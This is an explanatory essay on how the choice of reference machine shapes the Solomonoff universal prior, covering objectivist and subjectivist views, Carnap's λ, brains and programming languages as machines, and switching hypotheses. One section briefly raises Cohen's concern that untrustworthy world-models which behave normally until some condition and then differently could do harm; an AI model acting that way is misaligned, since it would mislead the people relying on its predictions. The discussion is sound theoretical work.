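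Another participant in the discussion didn't really doubt that Turing's own notation is within a few thousand bits of the right version of the prior, and someone replied, "Why not?" Even if the guess is correct, it doesn't settle the matter, because a difference of 3,000 bits changes a weight by a factor of about $10^{903}$, more than enough to reverse any preference between P and S mentioned so far.

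The probabilities in an infinite list of hypotheses must eventually fall towards zero on every machine, but this doesn't help objectivists either. It would remain true if someone shuffled the probabilities among the hypotheses at random, so it doesn't determine whether P comes before or after a particular S, or even before or after the first billion switching models.

An objectivist may answer that simplicity is a real feature of hypotheses, though nobody has defined it yet. The best evidence for this is how readily people agree about what is simple. Almost everyone finds V's inversion an odd thing to build into a machine, without needing a theorem. But these people have similar brains and grew up in the same world, so they could agree because of what they have learned, even if there is no objective simplicity.

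### The machine as a starting opinion

Subjectivists accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary and deny that this is a defect. What Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rationality requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another and to change by Bayes' rule, but it doesn't prescribe which prior to start from. A prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and nobody can justify them absolutely. Since choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the weights in a mixture, that choice is no more suspect than any other Bayesian's choice of prior.

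Solomonoff came to this position late. His early work continued a project of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a purely logical measure of how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Carnap first proposed a single function, then in 1952 replaced it with a family of functions indexed by a number λ. If there are two possible colours and all ten observations so far were green, the probability that the next is green is 11/12 with λ = 2 and 6/11 with λ = 100. Carnap's method requires a choice of λ, much as a universal prior requires a choice of reference machine.

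Carnap's functions ignore the order of the observations, so grue-like sequences pose no problem for them. Sterkenburg notes that 00001111 and 10101010 support the same prediction under Carnap's functions but should support different predictions under Solomonoff's prior. No value of the parameter λ makes a long run of zeros a reason to expect a 1 at step T. Solomonoff's prior takes order into account, which lets it learn patterns such as 0101 but also requires it to give some weight to every switching model.

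For years Solomonoff considered the dependence on the machine "a serious flaw in the concept" and looked for an objective machine, according to a passage that Sterkenburg quotes. He later saw the choice as an unavoidable way of putting prior information into the system. His *Algorithmic Probability* (2009) discusses subjectivity as one of the method's properties, along with completeness, incomputability and diversity.

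This subjectivist position is consistent, but it gives up an explanation of why S deserves less weight than P. Saying that S's program is longer now means that it is longer on the machine this person chose. A person who starts with V′ and expects a 1 at step T has coherent probabilities and updates them correctly, so a subjectivist can't accuse them of an error. The subjectivist may reply that Goodman's puzzle shows that no such explanation was ever available, but then program length only reflects a preference for P and gives no reason for it.

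A machine also probably doesn't express anyone's opinion accurately. It fixes the odds between every pair of hypotheses, including pairs its user has never thought about. Someone may choose the machine with 32-bit registers because its instructions look sensible, and later discover that it favours a count that starts again at step 4,294,967,296. Most people would then change the machine rather than start expecting the count to restart. Their opinion about the restart therefore predates their choice of machine and doesn't depend on it. The machine is still useful for assigning infinitely many weights that nobody could write down one at a time.

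### A human brain or a familiar language

If the reference machine should express what a person believes, one could use the person's brain as the machine. A simulated human who never dies would sit in an empty room with an endless notebook. The input bits would spell out instructions in English, and the human would write down the observations that follow from them. This setup is universal because someone who can carry out any written procedure can imitate any Turing machine by hand.

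On this machine, "A witch did it" is a 14-character program, or 112 bits at eight bits per character. It can be this short because the person already knows what a witch is supposed to want and can work out what she might do. A program with the same content for a bare Turing machine would have to describe a mind from scratch. A participant in the discussion of Dai's post generalised the point, saying that English favours explanations that involve agents, Turing machines favour discrete cellular automata, and some other language would favour continuous mathematics.

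The witch hypothesis has limited influence on predictions, because the instructions have to produce the whole record of observations, including hours of ordinary life in which no magic happens. Suppose the witch hypothesis explains one strange event in 500 fewer bits than a model based on physics, but the physics model predicts each ordinary second 10 bits better. The witch hypothesis then loses its advantage after 50 seconds. Physics doesn't start at a great disadvantage either, because the input can include an instruction to run a given Python program. That instruction takes perhaps a few hundred bits, so no hypothesis is much longer on the brain machine than in Python.

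An interpreter for the brain machine, written in Python, is enormous because it has to contain a description of the brain. The brain machine is like Müller's rigged machine, but it has a vast number of built-in shortcuts, most of which are useful in the world where brains evolved.

Accidents of vocabulary matter where evidence can't help. A person who has read Goodman can understand "All emeralds are grue" without further explanation, and it is one letter shorter than "All emeralds are green". At eight bits per letter, the shorter sentence gets 256 times the prior weight, though nobody thinks this is a reason to expect blue emeralds.

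The brain machine handles familiar changes better than a general penalty on branches would. People expect a lamp to burn out, milk to go sour and a child to stop growing, and English has short phrases for all of these. A prior that penalized every switching model would give less weight to these changes as well as to "the lamp turns blue in March". A brain treats them differently because it has seen many lamps fail and none turn blue. That experience is a good reason to trust the brain's predictions, but it also means that its prior is already the result of learning.

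A programming language is a less extreme choice, but familiar languages also differ from one another. In Python, whole numbers can grow without limit, so a program for the count that restarts at step 4,294,967,296 needs an extra operation. In C, an ordinary unsigned integer typically has 32 bits, so in a version of C with unlimited memory, a program for the count that never restarts needs extra code. Programmers find both languages natural, and the designers chose how integers work for speed and convenience, not because of what they expected the world to do.

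### Choosing a machine for its consequences

A designer can choose a reference machine because it makes the agent behave well, without deciding which machine is right. Cohen, for example, thought that untrustworthy world-models might do harm if they held enough of the posterior. If the dangerous models are those that behave normally until some condition is met and differently afterwards, the designer has a reason to give switching models little weight, even if that prior has no other justification.

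Such a preference is hard to build in. Suppose the designer multiplies a program's weight by $2^{-20}$ for every test it contains. Of the four short programs in the first section, C then loses a factor of a million relative to A, but D loses nothing because it lists its ten zeros and has no test. Longer programs can limit the penalty by passing their code as data to a stored interpreter. If that interpreter contains 30 tests, no hypothesis loses more than 600 bits plus the length of the interpreter. The designer can't penalise the behaviour directly either, because no algorithm can sort all programs into those that eventually switch and those that don't.

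If the designer succeeds anyway, the low weight of S is a fact about the agent and provides no evidence about the world. Suppose the designer believes that the rule will change at step T with a probability of one in a thousand, but builds an agent that gives this a probability of $2^{-40}$. A precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10,000 units if the rule changes. By the designer's estimate, the precaution is worth 10 units, so the agent should take it. The agent does not take it, because it values the precaution at about a hundred-millionth of a unit.

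The designer may accept such losses if false switching models could do much more damage than missed changes. This can be a good reason, but the comparison already uses the designer's probability for S, and the pragmatic argument gives no basis for choosing that probability. It would often be clearer to keep the agent's probabilities as close as possible to the designer's beliefs and account for the harm from the feared error in the agent's goals. Otherwise, anyone who reads the agent's probabilities as forecasts will think a change of rule is far less likely than the designer does.

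In a more radical version, the weights measure how much the agent cares about each possible world. A low weight for S then means that the agent hardly cares what happens after step T in a world where the rule changes. This isn't a prediction, so there is nothing for evidence to support. But the people living in that world would have good reason to object, and the agent couldn't answer them by appealing to program length.

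Sterkenburg finds a different pragmatic defence more promising, one modelled on Reichenbach's and described in the discussion of convergence. Even if it overcomes the difficulties raised there, it supports universal predictors in general, so it applies equally to U and V.

### Experience built into the machine

Evolution shaped brains to deal with our world, and people designed programming languages such as Python and C for tasks they met in it. If we call these natural reference machines because they suit our world, we are using experience to choose a prior that was supposed to come before experience.

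Building experience into the prior may be harmless. Let $x$ be the record of observations so far, and define a machine $U_x$ that runs each program as U would but deletes $x$ from the front of the output. If the output doesn't begin with $x$, $U_x$ prints nothing. The probability that random input makes $U_x$ print something beginning with $y$ is $M(xy)$, so the first predictions of $U_x$ are exactly those U makes after observing $x$. $U_x$ is also universal, since for every machine N there is a code that makes U print $x$ and then behave like N. A prior with experience built in can therefore be an ordinary universal prior on another machine, and using it is the same as learning from $x$ in advance.

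The designer then has to avoid counting $x$ twice. If $x$ favours one model over another by a thousand to one, and the designer builds $x$ into the machine and then also gives it to the agent as evidence, the odds shift by a factor of a million. Someone risks this error if they pick a language because known physics is short in it and then cite the success of known physics as evidence.

For P and S, however, building in the record makes no difference. Let $x$ consist of zeros from before step T. A program makes $U_x$ print the rest of P exactly when it makes U print all of P, and the same holds for S. Both description lengths, and the gap $b$ between them, are therefore the same on $U_x$ as on U. If the natural machine only stores experience, its bias toward P is the same as the starting machine's. Any stronger bias must come from an added assumption, since conditioning on the record can't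 produce it.

Experience can still be evidence about change. If twenty lamps have kept their colour for years, that record contradicts many models that predicted frequent changes. Those models have lost weight, so the twenty-first lamp is less likely to change soon. But a model that predicts every lamp will turn blue next March has lost no weight. Natural selection works in a similar way. Animals that expected sudden changes every day did badly, but an animal that expected one change on a single future date would have done as well as its rivals until that date.

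A participant in the discussion of Dai's post suspected that choosing a language and choosing a theory are much the same. On this view, induction is like Newton's method for solving equations, which improves a rough first guess at each round. People started with ordinary language and worked their way to mathematics, so the starting point need not matter much. The comparison explains why the circularity is harmless for most hypotheses. But Newton's method improves a guess by measuring how far it is from solving the equation, and no such measurement exists for S before step T.

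U's past success can't justify choosing it over V′, because V′ makes the same predictions at every step before T and has therefore predicted equally well. To conclude that U will keep predicting well after step T, we have to assume that a successful pattern continues, which is what the prior was supposed to justify. This circularity matters little to a designer who already expects rules to last and wants an agent that shares the expectation. But it defeats the claim that a universal prior gives someone without that expectation a reason to expect rules to last.

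Sterkenburg observes that arguments for a most natural machine "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". The practical advice that follows is to work out which assumptions a learning method makes and when they are appropriate. A designer worried about S would therefore estimate $b$ on the chosen machine and decide whether odds of $2^b$ to 1 against a change at step T are acceptable on other grounds.
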